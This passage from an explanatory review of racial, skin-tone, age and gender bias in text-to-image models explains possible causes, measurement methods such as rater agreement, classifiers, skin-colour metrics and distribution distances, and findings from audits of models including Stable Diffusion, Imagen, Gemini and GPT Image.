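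The figure of 0.68 points for prompts copied from the training captions makes the model look more faithful than it is. Many of those captions state a gender, which the model followed 98% of the time. For captions that didn't state one, the amplification was 2.05 points.

Matching didn't remove the effect for every prompt. With both corrections, 8.72 points remained when the prompt asked for "a portrait photo of" someone in an occupation. When it asked for "a photo of the face of" someone in an occupation, 1.11 points remained, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Guidance could account for some of the remainder, but the study used a fixed guidance scale, so it can't separate the effect of guidance from that of training.

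An equivalent study for race would compare the model's output with training pictures whose captions don't mention race. The gender results can't replace that study, because captions mention gender much more often than race, at least in COCO.

### Compression and human preferences

Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder then expands the result to full size. Smith and colleagues argue that this compression favours features common in the training data and may discard details of rarer groups, such as particular skin tones or face shapes. They call this a "bias bottleneck" but offer no experiment to support it. A direct test would compress and expand real photographs of people with light and dark skin, without generating anything, and compare the errors.

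Even if the claim is correct, compression probably doesn't explain the default person, because a model that draws a Black doctor on request has evidently kept enough information to do so. Lost detail would matter more in a picture of a rash on dark skin, where a small difference in colour or texture can change the diagnosis.

Developers can also tune a trained model on pictures that people like. Suppose half of a model's pictures show group A, and raters comparing random pairs pick A in 60% of the pairs that contain both groups. A model trained only on the winners would draw A 55% of the time, and about 60% after a second round. A slight preference for young or light-skinned faces could therefore accumulate even if no rater was aware of it.

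The available evidence on whether selecting for visual quality favours certain groups of people is indirect and concerns gender. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more training than version 1.4 on pictures selected for their visual quality. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, its apparent amplification was slightly lower, at 12.07 points against 12.57, so the extra training did not make the gender imbalance worse. Kim and colleagues' method for stabilising guidance reduced FLUX.2 klein's worst gender imbalance from 44.3 to 36.0 points away from an even split. They measured quality with PickScore, a program trained on people's choices between generated pictures, and the average score barely moved, from 21.15 to 21.18. If PickScore had strongly favoured the overrepresented gender, the average should have fallen. Neither result rules out a preference for certain races or ages.

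### Generated pictures as training data

People post generated pictures online, where developers may collect them to train later models. This could affect the defaults of those models, but it can't explain the defaults of the first Stable Diffusion models, because LAION gathered their training pictures before image generators were in wide use.

Training models on pictures generated by earlier models makes a skew grow only if each model exaggerates its training data. Suppose that 70% of the people in real photographs are white, that half of every new training set comes from the previous model, and that each model's output is 5 points whiter than its training set. The training set then drifts from 70% white towards 75% over successive models, and goes no further because half of it is always real photographs. Without real photographs it would keep drifting towards 100%, but if the models didn't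 amplify the skew, it would stay at 70% however many generated pictures it contained. The size of the amplification, which is disputed, therefore matters more over many generations of models than for one.

The drift could also go the other way. If a product rewrites prompts to vary the people in its pictures, those pictures may be more diverse than the photographs they are mixed with.

Machines can also write captions. Seshadri and colleagues suggest automatically rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts that people type. This could preserve the habit of naming race only when people aren't white. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) analysed texts that such models wrote about ten sets of matched pictures. Words like "Black" and "African-American" appeared frequently in the texts about Black people, while the texts about white people didn't call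 them white. However, some of these texts were invented life stories rather than captions, and Zhao and colleagues found no racial terms in the captions from five of the six systems they tested.

### What outsiders can't see in closed models

Outsiders can't repeat most of these measurements on the closed models of 2025 and 2026. Counting the people in a training set requires the pictures, and Seshadri and colleagues' comparison also requires the captions, but OpenAI's 2026 system card lists only broad categories of source. Even Stable Diffusion has this problem in one component, CLIP, whose training data OpenAI never released.

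Guidance is equally hard to study from outside. Kim and colleagues could vary it in FLUX.2 klein because anyone can download the model, but a chatbot user usually can't change the guidance scale or compare the result with what an empty prompt produces. The image generator that OpenAI built into ChatGPT in 2025 does not use diffusion, but guidance may still affect its pictures because, as Pfrommer and colleagues note, developers of other kinds of generator have adopted similar techniques.

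Outsiders can send prompts and count the results, as *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* did with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Such a count measures the combined effect of the training pictures, captions, encoder, sampling settings, tuning and any hidden change to the prompt. If a new version draws fewer white doctors than the last, the developer may have changed the training data or merely added a few words to each prompt, and outsiders can't tell which from the pictures alone.

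## How can race, skin tone and age be measured in people who do not exist?

To count who appears in a model's pictures, auditors must assign each person a perceived race and age. They get these judgments from human raters or from classifiers that imitate human raters. For skin tone, they can also measure the colours in the picture. Some methods avoid racial labels by comparing pictures with one another.

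### Human raters

In a manual audit, two or more people look at each picture separately and choose from a fixed list of labels. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead when nearly all the pictures show one group, because two people who wrote "white" every time without looking would never disagree. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two raters, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

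κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same labels at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two raters each label 90 of 100 pictures white and give the same label to 86. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. If each had labelled half the pictures white, the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. An audit of a model that draws almost only white people can therefore report high agreement even though its raters seldom agree on which pictures show people who are not white.

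Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, had two members of their team label the race of the people in 300 generated pictures. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.786, which researchers conventionally call substantial. The human labellers in Girrbach and colleagues' study of web photographs reached only 0.65 on a similar scale. Labelling the web photographs was probably harder because they show people at all angles and distances, while the generated pictures were front-facing portraits in the style of an identity card.

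Within a single study, raters can also agree less about some groups than others. For the Hispanic category, Mucher and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of only 0.463. In 59% of these disagreements the other label was white, and in 33% it was Asian. Since Hispanic people may be of any race, more training for the raters may not improve agreement much.

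Kappa measures consistency rather than accuracy. Two raters from the same university may agree nearly every time because they share an idea of what a Latino person looks like, and still see the pictures differently from viewers in Mexico City.

### Classifiers and the people they copy

Human labelling is too slow for tens of thousands of pictures, so most large audits use a classifier. A dedicated race classifier is trained on photographs that people have labelled, and it predicts the label those people would have chosen.

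To build *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) collected 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo site Flickr, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to label each one by race, gender and age. Three workers saw each face, and a label counted if at least two of them chose it. If all three differed, three more workers tried, and the researchers discarded the face if they could not agree either. The remaining faces are therefore easier to classify than faces in general. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) uses the term "black-annotated" instead of "Black" as a reminder that strangers assigned the *FairFace* labels.

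A classifier trained on FairFace returns one of seven races and one of nine age bands. Kärkkäinen and Joo tested theirs on new photographs from Twitter, news outlets and protests, which Mechanical Turk workers had labelled. It matched the workers' race label for 93% of white faces, 82% of Black faces, 76% of East Asian faces, 74% of Middle Eastern faces, 61% of Indian faces, 38% of Southeast Asian faces and 25% of Latino faces. Its accuracy was 96% for gender but only 54% for age band. Age accuracy was highest for children under 10, at 80%, and lowest for people between 30 and 49, at 43%.

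These errors can distort an audit badly. If 20 of 100 generated people look Latino to viewers, a classifier that recognises a quarter of them will count about 5, plus any other people it mislabels as Latino. In principle an auditor can correct the count with

true share = (counted share − f) / (s − f)

where s is the share of Latino faces that the classifier recognises and f is the share of other faces that it wrongly calls Latino. But with s at 25%, the correction is very sensitive to f. A counted share of 5% becomes 13% if f is 2%, and 9% if f is 3%.

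DeepFace, the free program used for the race and age figures in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, has six racial categories: Asian, white, Middle Eastern, Indian, Latino and Black. Its developer's tutorial, *Race and Ethnicity Prediction in Keras*, describes building the race model from VGG-Face, an existing face recognition network with 2,622 outputs. The developer kept the early layers fixed and retrained the last seven to give six outputs, one per race. The outputs are scores that add up to 1. An audit that keeps only the highest score treats a face with 0.40 for white and 0.38 for Middle Eastern the same as a face with 0.99 for white. The DeepFace documentation lists an average error of 4.65 years for age and an accuracy of 97.44% for gender, but no accuracy for race.

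Other tools are less precise about age. A developer's model card, *age gender race prediction*, reports average errors on one set of photographs of 4.66 years for the developer's own model, 5.84 for MiVOLO v2 and 8.86 for CLIP. Developers' comparisons with rivals deserve some caution, but an error of almost nine years would make CLIP a poor choice for counting people over 60. All these figures come from real photographs, and age classifiers could be less accurate on generated faces, which often have unnaturally smooth skin.

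A vision-language model can do the same job without special training. Mucher and colleagues gave each picture to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it to choose one of five labels: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. The model's kappa with the two human raters averaged 0.715, not far below the 0.786 between the raters themselves. However, it tended to label people Hispanic when the human raters had labeled them white. It is also harder to tell whose judgments such a model reflects, because it learned from a vast mixture of pictures and text rather than from a known group of raters.

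*Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) used FairFace photographs to audit the links that vision-language models make between health professions and people's race and sex. Its title gives two examples. If the model that labels generated pictures makes such links, a surgical gown could change the race it assigns to an ambiguous face. An audit of those pictures would then find a stereotype that came partly from the labelling model.

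### Skin tone scales and colour values

Dermatologists have long used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types and describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. A picture can't show whether someone burns or tans, so auditors match the skin's colour to six reference shades. The scale also separates light skin more finely than dark skin. A scale published in 2023 by the sociologist Ellis Monk has ten tones and covers the world's range of skin colours more evenly. Mucher and colleagues considered it but found neighbouring tones too similar to tell apart by sampling colours from a picture.

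They used CIELAB instead, an international system that describes any visible colour with three numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. The individual typology angle combines two of them into a single figure for skin:

ITA = arctan[(L* − 50) / b*]

A higher angle means lighter skin. By the usual convention, skin is "light" between 41 and 55 degrees, "intermediate" between 28 and 41, and "tan" between 10 and 28. Skin with L* = 70 and b* = 20 has an angle of 45 degrees, which is light. If a shadow lowers L* to 60, the angle falls to 27 degrees and the same skin counts as tan. If a warm lamp instead raises b* to 25 and leaves L* at 70, the angle is 39 degrees and the skin counts as intermediate.

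Image models like to use soft shadows and warm, film-like light, so raw colours can make people seem darker than a viewer would judge them to be. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* describes a procedure to reduce this problem:

1. Even out the contrast in lightness, then blend the result half and half with the original picture.
2. Treat the brightest parts of the background as white, and shift all the colours in the picture to match.
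3. Find the face, and remove the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth.
4. Sort the remaining pixels into four groups of similar colour, and average the largest groups until they cover at least 36% of the skin, which leaves out most glare and deep shadow.
5. Match the result to the nearest shade on each scale.

The second step works only if the brightest part of the background is white. A person in front of a cream wall or a sunset would come out too blue. Mucher and colleagues used a simpler method, averaging the color of all the visible skin that a face-parsing network found. They also asked for a clean background in every prompt, but acknowledge that shadows and lighting can still distort their measurements.

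Correcting for lighting does not remove the effect of make-up. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* found that the women measured darker than the men, and attributes part of the difference to blush and warm-toned make-up on the cheeks. Blush mainly raises a*, the redness value. The choice of measure therefore matters, because the typology angle leaves a* out, while matching a colour to the Monk scale uses all three colour values.

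Skin tone is also a poor substitute for race. Kärkkäinen and Joo found that the typology angle in their photographs could not separate East Asian from white people. Conversely, skin tone in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image's pictures of "a person" averaged 5.14 on the ten-step Monk scale, even though DeepFace labelled almost all of that model's people white.

Some audits use skin tone as a sign of race anyway. *New Job, New Gender?* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes BiasPainter, a tool that asks a model to edit 54 photographs of real people, each with 228 prompts such as "a person who is a lawyer". The prompts don't call for a change of race, so the tool compares the average brightness of the facial skin before and after, and treats a large change as a sign that the model changed the person's race. The design is clever because it needs no racial label for the generated face. But it would also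 count a change in lighting as a change of race, for example if the model moved the lawyer from a sunny street to a dim office. The paper had a reason to avoid automatic labels, as it put the accuracy of an earlier CLIP-based method at only 40% for race.

### Measuring without racial labels

*Stable Bias*, a 2023 paper by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, introduced a method that never assigns a race to anyone. The researchers combined 17 words for ethnicity with four for gender to make 68 prompts of the form "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work". Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2 each produced ten pictures per prompt, 2,040 in total. A question-answering network converted each picture into a list of numbers while answering a question about the person's appearance, and a clustering program sorted the lists into 24 groups of similar pictures, called regions. The researchers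 then generated pictures for 146 professions without naming any ethnicity or gender, and assigned each picture to the nearest region.

The words in the original prompts show what each region contains. Of all the profession pictures, 40.1% fell in one region made up mostly of pictures from prompts for white men and for people of unspecified gender. Another 2.7% fell in the region most typical of Black women, and 1.9% in the one most typical of Black men.

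Luccioni and colleagues also grouped the professions by their share of Black workers in American labour statistics. In the top fifth, an average of 22.1% of workers were Black. Regions in which "Black" was one of the leading words accounted for 16.8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of those professions, 16.1% of Stable Diffusion 2's and 4.5% of DALL·E 2's. DALL·E 2's share was almost the same for professions with few Black workers as for those with many.

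These regions are broader than the comparison suggests. One of them, with 3.1% of the profession pictures, has "Southeast Asian" as its most common ethnicity and "Black" as its second, so the true shortage of Black people was probably larger. The method also relies on how the models depict each group. Luccioni and colleagues noticed many stereotypical headdresses in pictures of Native Americans, so a Native American accountant drawn in a plain suit might be assigned to a region for white or Latino men.

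Later methods need even less preparation. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) describes a program that examines pictures of an occupation, proposes ten ways to group them, and measures how uneven each grouping is. Its results matched human judgments of the direction of the bias 72.3% of the time, so it is better suited to finding unexpected patterns than to measuring known ones. *SCALEX* (2025) tests, for example, whether a model's internal representation of "a doctor" is closer to that of a man or a woman. This avoids labelling any pictures, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for commercial models.

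Association tests look for stereotypes instead of counting people. They come from psychology, where the Implicit Association Test times how quickly people pair, say, flowers with pleasant words. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *T2IAT*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated pictures of a concept from a neutral prompt, then from the same prompt with pleasant words added, and then with unpleasant words. The association of a neutral picture x is

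Asc(x) = mean cos(x, a) − mean cos(x, b)

where a stands for the pleasant pictures, b for the unpleasant ones, and cos for the similarity between two pictures according to CLIP. A positive score means that the neutral picture looks more like the pleasant ones. The test compares the average score of two concepts and divides the difference by the standard deviation to give an effect size, d, for which 0.8 counts as large.

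Flowers had a much more pleasant association than insects (d = 1.49), as they do for people. Portraits of people with typically European American names had a slightly more pleasant association than portraits of people with typically African American names (d = 0.32), but the difference could easily be chance. For skin tone, Wang and colleagues found a large effect in the opposite direction, with light skin having the more unpleasant association (d = −1.24). Later papers sometimes report this result backwards. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, for example, cites the test as linking lighter skin with positive feelings.

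Neither reading has firm support. Random reshuffling of the prompts produced a difference as large as the one for skin tone 1.9% of the time, and with eight tests there is about a 14% chance that at least one would look that strong by luck. Wang and colleagues compared the scores with students' impressions, and the two rankings agreed moderately well, but the comparison covered concepts such as flowers, weapons and careers and left out race and skin tone. They also warn that CLIP may add its own biases, which is a serious concern for race because CLIP matches the word "person" most readily with white faces.

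### Total variation distance

Once an audit has a share for each group, it needs a way to compare them with the reference distribution. Total variation distance adds up the differences and halves the result:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P(x) is the share of group x in the pictures, and Q(x) is its share in the reference. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the pictures and the reference have no group in common.

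Suppose the people in a model's pictures are 90% white, 4% Black, 3% Asian and 3% Hispanic, and the reference shares are 60%, 13%, 6% and 21%. The differences are 30, 9, 3 and 18 points, which add up to 60. Half of that is 30 points, so the distance is 0.30. This means 30 of every 100 pictures would have to show someone from a different group for the shares to match.

The distance doesn't show which groups are missing. A model whose people were 30% white, 22% Black, 9% Asian and 39% Hispanic would also score 0.30, with the opposite skew. The distance also depends on the categories. If the auditor counted Hispanic people as white, the first model would have 93% white people against a reference of 81%, and its distance would fall from 0.30 to 0.12. Such mergers are common. The classifier described in *age gender race prediction* has an option that counts Middle Eastern people as white to match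 the American census.

Chance also inflates the figure. A model that matched this reference perfectly would still score about 0.06 on average in a sample of 100 pictures, because random variation can only increase its distance from the reference.

### An audit with occupations, places and surnames

Mucher and colleagues applied several of these methods together. They borrowed their design from American discrimination law, where courts accept evidence based on neighbourhoods or surnames, which appear neutral but correlate with race. Their 150 prompts asked for a person in a certain occupation, from a certain place or with a certain last name, with 50 prompts of each kind, and none named a race. The researchers chose occupations, places and names that were among the most common for each racial group. They generated 100 pictures per prompt with each of three models, 45,000 in all. The models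 were Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, and FLUX Schnell from the German company Black Forest Labs, all of them fast, cheap versions.

After Gemini had labelled every picture, the researchers calculated the distance between each prompt's results and American census data. The averages were:

| Model | Places | Occupations | Surnames | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
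| FLUX Schnell | 0.299 | 0.330 | 0.302 | 0.310 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.299 | 0.312 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.523 | 0.452 |

All three models generated too few Black people by this standard. Imagen was the most extreme, with 172 people classified as Black in about 15,000 pictures. For every prompt where the census share was above 5%, Imagen generated fewer Black people than that share predicts, and "A person from Baltimore" was a typical case. FLUX generated more Black people than Imagen, but the overall distance doesn't show this because it is almost the same for both models.

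Stable Diffusion had the largest distance from the census for a different reason. It drew a smaller share of white people and a much larger share of Asian people, including among chief executives and actors. Mucher and colleagues point out that its output looks more like the world's population, so a global reference could have changed the ranking.

A short distance isn't always a good sign, particularly for surnames. "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim" scored below 0.1 in every model, but a model can achieve that by drawing nearly all Schmidts as white and all Chens as Asian. The models did worse on names less tied to one national origin. All of them drew too few Black people for surnames such as "Charles", which many Black Americans have.

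Uncertainty about the Hispanic label affects all these figures. Imagen was the only model that consistently drew a larger share of Hispanic people than the census for places, but Gemini tended to label white-looking people Hispanic, which may explain some of that excess. The finding that Black people were underrepresented is more certain, since raters disagreed most about the Hispanic category.

Measuring skin tone reveals differences that racial shares miss. People labelled Black were much darker in Stable Diffusion's pictures, with an average lightness of 31.5, than in FLUX's (48.0) or Imagen's (50.1). Stable Diffusion also had the widest range of skin tones, although its racial shares were the furthest from the census. FLUX's Black people tended to be lighter when the prompt named an occupation than when it named a place or surname, but the researchers found no significant relation between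 lightness and an occupation's pay.

Finally, Mucher and colleagues measured how much the people in each group resembled one another. They converted each picture into two lists of numbers, one from CLIP for the whole picture and one from a face recognition network for the face alone. The homogeneity gap is the average similarity between pictures in the same group minus the average similarity between pictures in different groups. A large gap means that a model draws a group with little variety, which can be a sign of stereotyping even when the group appears often enough.

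In all three models, people classified as Black were more alike than people in the other racial groups. Their gap in facial similarity was 0.110 in FLUX, which otherwise produced the most varied faces. For people classified as Asian in Stable Diffusion and Imagen, the gap was larger for whole pictures than for faces, which suggests that the models repeated a style of picture more than a face. In Imagen, very dark faces were especially similar, with a score of 0.405 compared with 0.183 for medium ones, but the score for very dark faces is based on only 40 pictures.

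Part of this sameness could come from the face recognition network. Kärkkäinen and Joo ran into this problem in 2019, when a collection of mostly white faces appeared surprisingly diverse. They concluded that their comparison network was good at telling white faces apart because it had been trained on mostly white faces. Such a network would rate Black faces as more alike than they are. The audit didn't use the same network to measure real photographs of each group, which would show how much of the gap comes from the image model.

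### What a sound audit must report

- **The model:** its exact name and version, the date, whether the auditor used an app or a programming interface, any settings such as guidance, and whether the product rewrites prompts.
- **The prompts:** their full wording and the number of pictures for each, including refusals and pictures that the auditor discarded because no face was visible.
- **The raters:** who they were, how many saw each picture, and which labels they could choose from, including "can't tell". For a classifier, the report should give its version and, where known, the source of its training labels.
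- **Agreement on generated pictures:** kappa and plain agreement for each attribute, with separate figures for each racial group. An overall kappa of 0.786 gives no warning of 0.463 for one category.
- **Skin tone separately from race:** the scale or colour values, the area of skin sampled, the correction for lighting, and a check on how far make-up changes the result.
- **The reference distribution:** its source, year and country, the reason for choosing it, and any categories the auditor merged.
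- **The share of every group:** a single distance can't show who is missing. Each share also needs a margin of error, which should allow for the fact that 100 pictures from one prompt are less informative than one picture from each of 100 prompts.
- **A tolerance, set in advance:** Smith and colleagues found that most comparisons of quality between groups assume that any gap at all is a failure and don't account for uncertainty, which makes it hard to separate a real disparity from noise.
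- **The pictures themselves:** other researchers can then relabel them, which matters most for commercial models that the developer may withdraw within a year.

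## Whom do image models draw when no race is named?

Most audited image models draw mainly white people when the prompt doesn't mention race. The white share ranges from nearly everyone in some models to less than the American census figure in at least one. It also depends on the wording of the prompt, and judging the images by skin tone can give a different impression than judging them by race.

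### Early audits, 2022 to 2025

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures for each of ten occupations, with prompts such as "A photo of the face of a software developer". They ran CLIP on photographs of people who had reported their own race and averaged the results separately for white, Black and Asian people. They then assigned each generated face to the race with the closest average. By this measure, 99% of the software developers were white, compared with 56% in American labour statistics. With only three categories, some of the 99% may have looked Latino or Middle Eastern to a human viewer.

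In the United States, cooks are more likely than chefs to identify as white, but most of the generated cooks were not white and most of the generated chefs were. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, so this result supports the theory that models associate whiteness with status rather than simply defaulting to white people. The theory also fits the images generated for other prompts, which showed "an attractive person" with light skin and "a poor person" and "a thug" with dark skin.

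Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 50 pictures for the prompt "a front-facing photo of a person" and 50 for each of 135 variants that named a gender, a continent or a country. For each variant, they used CLIP to compare every picture with every picture of "a person", and averaged the 2,500 similarity scores. The average was 0.71 for a person from Europe and 0.68 for North America, but 0.43 for Africa and 0.41 for Asia.

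These scores measure resemblance, so 0.71 doesn't mean 71% of the people looked European. Clothing and backgrounds could also affect the scores. The evidence that the default person was a man is weaker, because the scores were 0.64 for "a man" and 0.59 for "a woman".

A similar default appeared within Oceania. Pictures of "a person from Oceania" were much more similar to those of Australians (0.77) and New Zealanders (0.74) than to those of Papua New Guineans (0.31). Population might justify the high score for Australia, the region's most populous country, but not the one for New Zealand, which has fewer people than Papua New Guinea.

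For *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi generated pictures from the prompt "person", and most of the people in them were white. None of DALL·E 2's pictures showed anyone who looked East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern, and none of Stable Diffusion 1's showed anyone who looked Latino or Middle Eastern.

Naik and Nushi also had crowd workers label 50 pictures for each of about 44 occupations. Black people were absent from the pictures of 72% of the occupations in DALL·E 2 and 37% in Stable Diffusion. Chance explains few of these absences, because even if 5% of the people in an occupation were Black, a random set of 50 would include none of them just 8% of the time.

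However, both models underrepresented white people among childcare workers and housekeepers by more than 50% compared with American labour statistics. OpenAI had taken steps to vary the skin tones in DALL·E 2's pictures, but that can't explain the same result in Stable Diffusion. An association between race and status is a better explanation.

In a later, more interpretive study, *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI*, Jääskeläinen, Sharma and colleagues (2025) examined 180 pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and concluded that the default person was white, able-bodied and masculine-looking. They chose prompts to bring out contrasts such as wealth and poverty, so their analysis is better evidence of how the model portrays groups than of how often it draws them.

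### Gemini and GPT Image in January 2026

Roberto Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* is a much larger audit of two commercial models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestri generated 400 pictures per prompt with each model at its default settings, for a total of 3,200 across both models. DeepFace found a face in every picture and assigned it a race and a sex.

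DeepFace labelled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's images and 96.9% of those in GPT's as white, and the pattern held for all four prompts. It labelled the rest of Gemini's 1,600 people as Latino (42) or Middle Eastern (23), and none as Black or Asian. GPT's images included 38 people labelled Black, 6 labelled Asian and 6 labelled Latino. If DeepFace's labels are right, Gemini's true share of Black people for these prompts is very unlikely to exceed 0.2%.

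In OpenAI's own test of its GPT-4o image generator in March 2025, 67% of the people drawn were white. The two tests used different models, prompts and classifiers, so they don't show that OpenAI's models came to draw a larger share of white people over those ten months.

By default, GPT drew mostly men (70.6%) and Gemini drew mostly women (93.7%). Gemini did so for every prompt, but GPT's default depended on the word used. The table shows these results alongside skin tone. Higher Monk numbers mean darker skin, and types IV to VI are the darker half of the Fitzpatrick scale.

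| Prompt | Men, GPT | Men, Gemini | Average Monk tone, GPT | Average Monk tone, Gemini | Types IV–VI, GPT | Types IV–VI, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% | 3.50 | 4.16 | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% | 3.52 | 5.14 | 0.2% | 17.9% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% | 3.85 | 4.46 | 0.8% | 24.5% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% | 3.42 | 4.49 | 0.0% | 11.0% |

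Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for the male bias of its training data. The result included no Black or Asian people, which is odd if Google did tune the model for diversity.

### Why race and skin tone gave different results

The people Gemini drew had darker skin on average than those GPT drew for every prompt. They also covered a wider range of Fitzpatrick types, although on the Monk scale their skin tones varied more than GPT's for only one of the four prompts. About 245 of the 1,600 people Gemini drew had skin of Fitzpatrick type IV or darker, but DeepFace labelled only 65 of the 1,600 as anything other than white. It therefore labelled at least 180 people with type IV or darker skin as white.

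Both results can be true of many of these people, because type IV includes olive and light brown skin, which some southern Europeans have. Gemini may have varied skin colour while keeping facial features that viewers associate with white people.

Make-up, which the women wore more often, could explain part of the difference between the models if it was heavier in Gemini's pictures, but the results for individual prompts don't support it as the main cause. In GPT's pictures, "someone" produced 72.5% women and "a human being" 0.8%, yet the average skin tones were almost identical. In Gemini's pictures, "a person" and "someone" both produced at least 99% women, but the average skin tone for "a person" was noticeably darker.

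Lighting is harder to rule out, because Balestri's colour correction works poorly when the brightest part of the background isn't white. If the prompt "a person" tends to produce portraits in warm evening light, the correction could leave some of that warmth in the image. Repeating the test with a plain white background in every prompt would help separate lighting from skin colour.

DeepFace may also have mislabelled some people as white. But when Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, applied it to 8,000 pictures of people at work from four versions of Stable Diffusion, it labelled only 59.1% white. The much higher figures for Gemini and GPT are therefore unlikely to be due to the classifier alone.

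The labels for the few people not counted as white are less reliable. GPT's pictures included 38 people labelled Black, but only four people of any race were measured as having type IV skin, and none as having darker skin. At least 34 of the 38 were therefore measured as type III or lighter. GPT may have drawn light-skinned Black people, the colour correction may have made their skin too light, or DeepFace may have been wrong about their race. Balestri has published the pictures, so human raters could check.

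### When the prompt names a race

Naming a race usually changes who appears, but it can also change the setting. When Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a man of a given nationality with his car, the American's car was shiny and the Ethiopian's was in poor condition. "An African man and his fancy house" still produced a simple hut or a broken building. When they described the African man as "wealthy", he appeared in a suit, but the house stayed the same.

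Some prompts that contradicted a stereotype also failed to override it. Most pictures of "a white poor person" showed people with dark skin, some of them with blue eyes. Adding "from diverse cultures" produced more varied software developers, but "terrorist" still produced people with features associated with the Middle East. Bianchi and colleagues sought out striking cases, so these examples don't show how often such failures occur.

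Naik and Nushi found that at least 9% of DALL·E 2's pictures of a "black mail carrier" and a "black crane operator" showed white people. For "a Middle Eastern special ed teacher", 17% of Stable Diffusion's pictures showed white people and 21% showed Indian people. Correcting one bias could introduce another. DALL·E 2 drew mostly men for "an announcer", and when Naik and Nushi asked for "a female announcer", most of the women looked East Asian.

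Stable Diffusion 2.1 also sexualised women from some countries more than others. Ghosh and Caliskan ran its pictures of these women through a program that detects sexual content. The average probability of sexual content was 0.77 for Venezuelan women, 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women, although none of the prompts asked for it.

A more recent audit, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026), tested 27 models released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8. Its main prompts combined one of 14 racial, ethnic or national groups with a sex and an occupation. Two programs trained on human ratings of attractiveness scored the faces. Both programs gave white people higher average scores than Black or Nigerian people in all 27 models.

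The programs could be biased towards white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also ran them on photographs of real people. The gap between white and Black people was 0.23 standard deviations on one program and 0.38 on the other, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 for generated people. The image models therefore seem to add to whatever bias the programs have. The comparison can't rule out that the same smooth skin or flattering light raises a white face's score more than a Black face's.

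Models can also give some groups less variety, as Mucher and colleagues found for Black people.

### Models that don't fit the pattern

Not every image model has a white default. In Mucher and colleagues' audit, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo drew a smaller share of white people than in US census figures, while Imagen 4 Fast and FLUX Schnell drew a larger share.

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) found even larger differences among eight models that anyone can download, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. The researchers generated 1,000 faces per model with the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing" and classified them with FairFace. More than 80% of the faces were white in Proteus, SANA and Kolors, but about 90% were Asian in Hunyuan. Black faces made up about 20% in Qwen-Image and Wan2.1, slightly above Black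 people's estimated 17% share of the world's population, and less than 1% in four other models.

The developer's country did not reliably predict whom a model drew. Kolors, a Chinese model, drew mostly white people, and writing the prompt in Chinese increased the share of white people in three of the four Chinese models. The size of the white excess also depends on the reference population. Wei and colleagues estimate that white people make up about 11% of the world's population, so even a model that matched the demographics of the United States would show a large white excess compared with the world. The excess in the Western models shrank when Wei and colleagues compared them with the United States and Europe instead.

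Even when each race has a reasonable share of the images, a group defined by race, sex and age together can be nearly absent. Of the people drawn by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 13.9% were Black and 17.2% were women, but only 0.6% were Black women under 40. If race, sex and age had been unrelated, that share would have been about 2.3%.

Averaged over the eight models, the share of people drawn as white rose from 49% with the plain prompt to 81% when the prompt asked for "a disgusted person". Other negative emotions also raised the share. These results complicate the idea that models draw people as white mainly in flattering roles.

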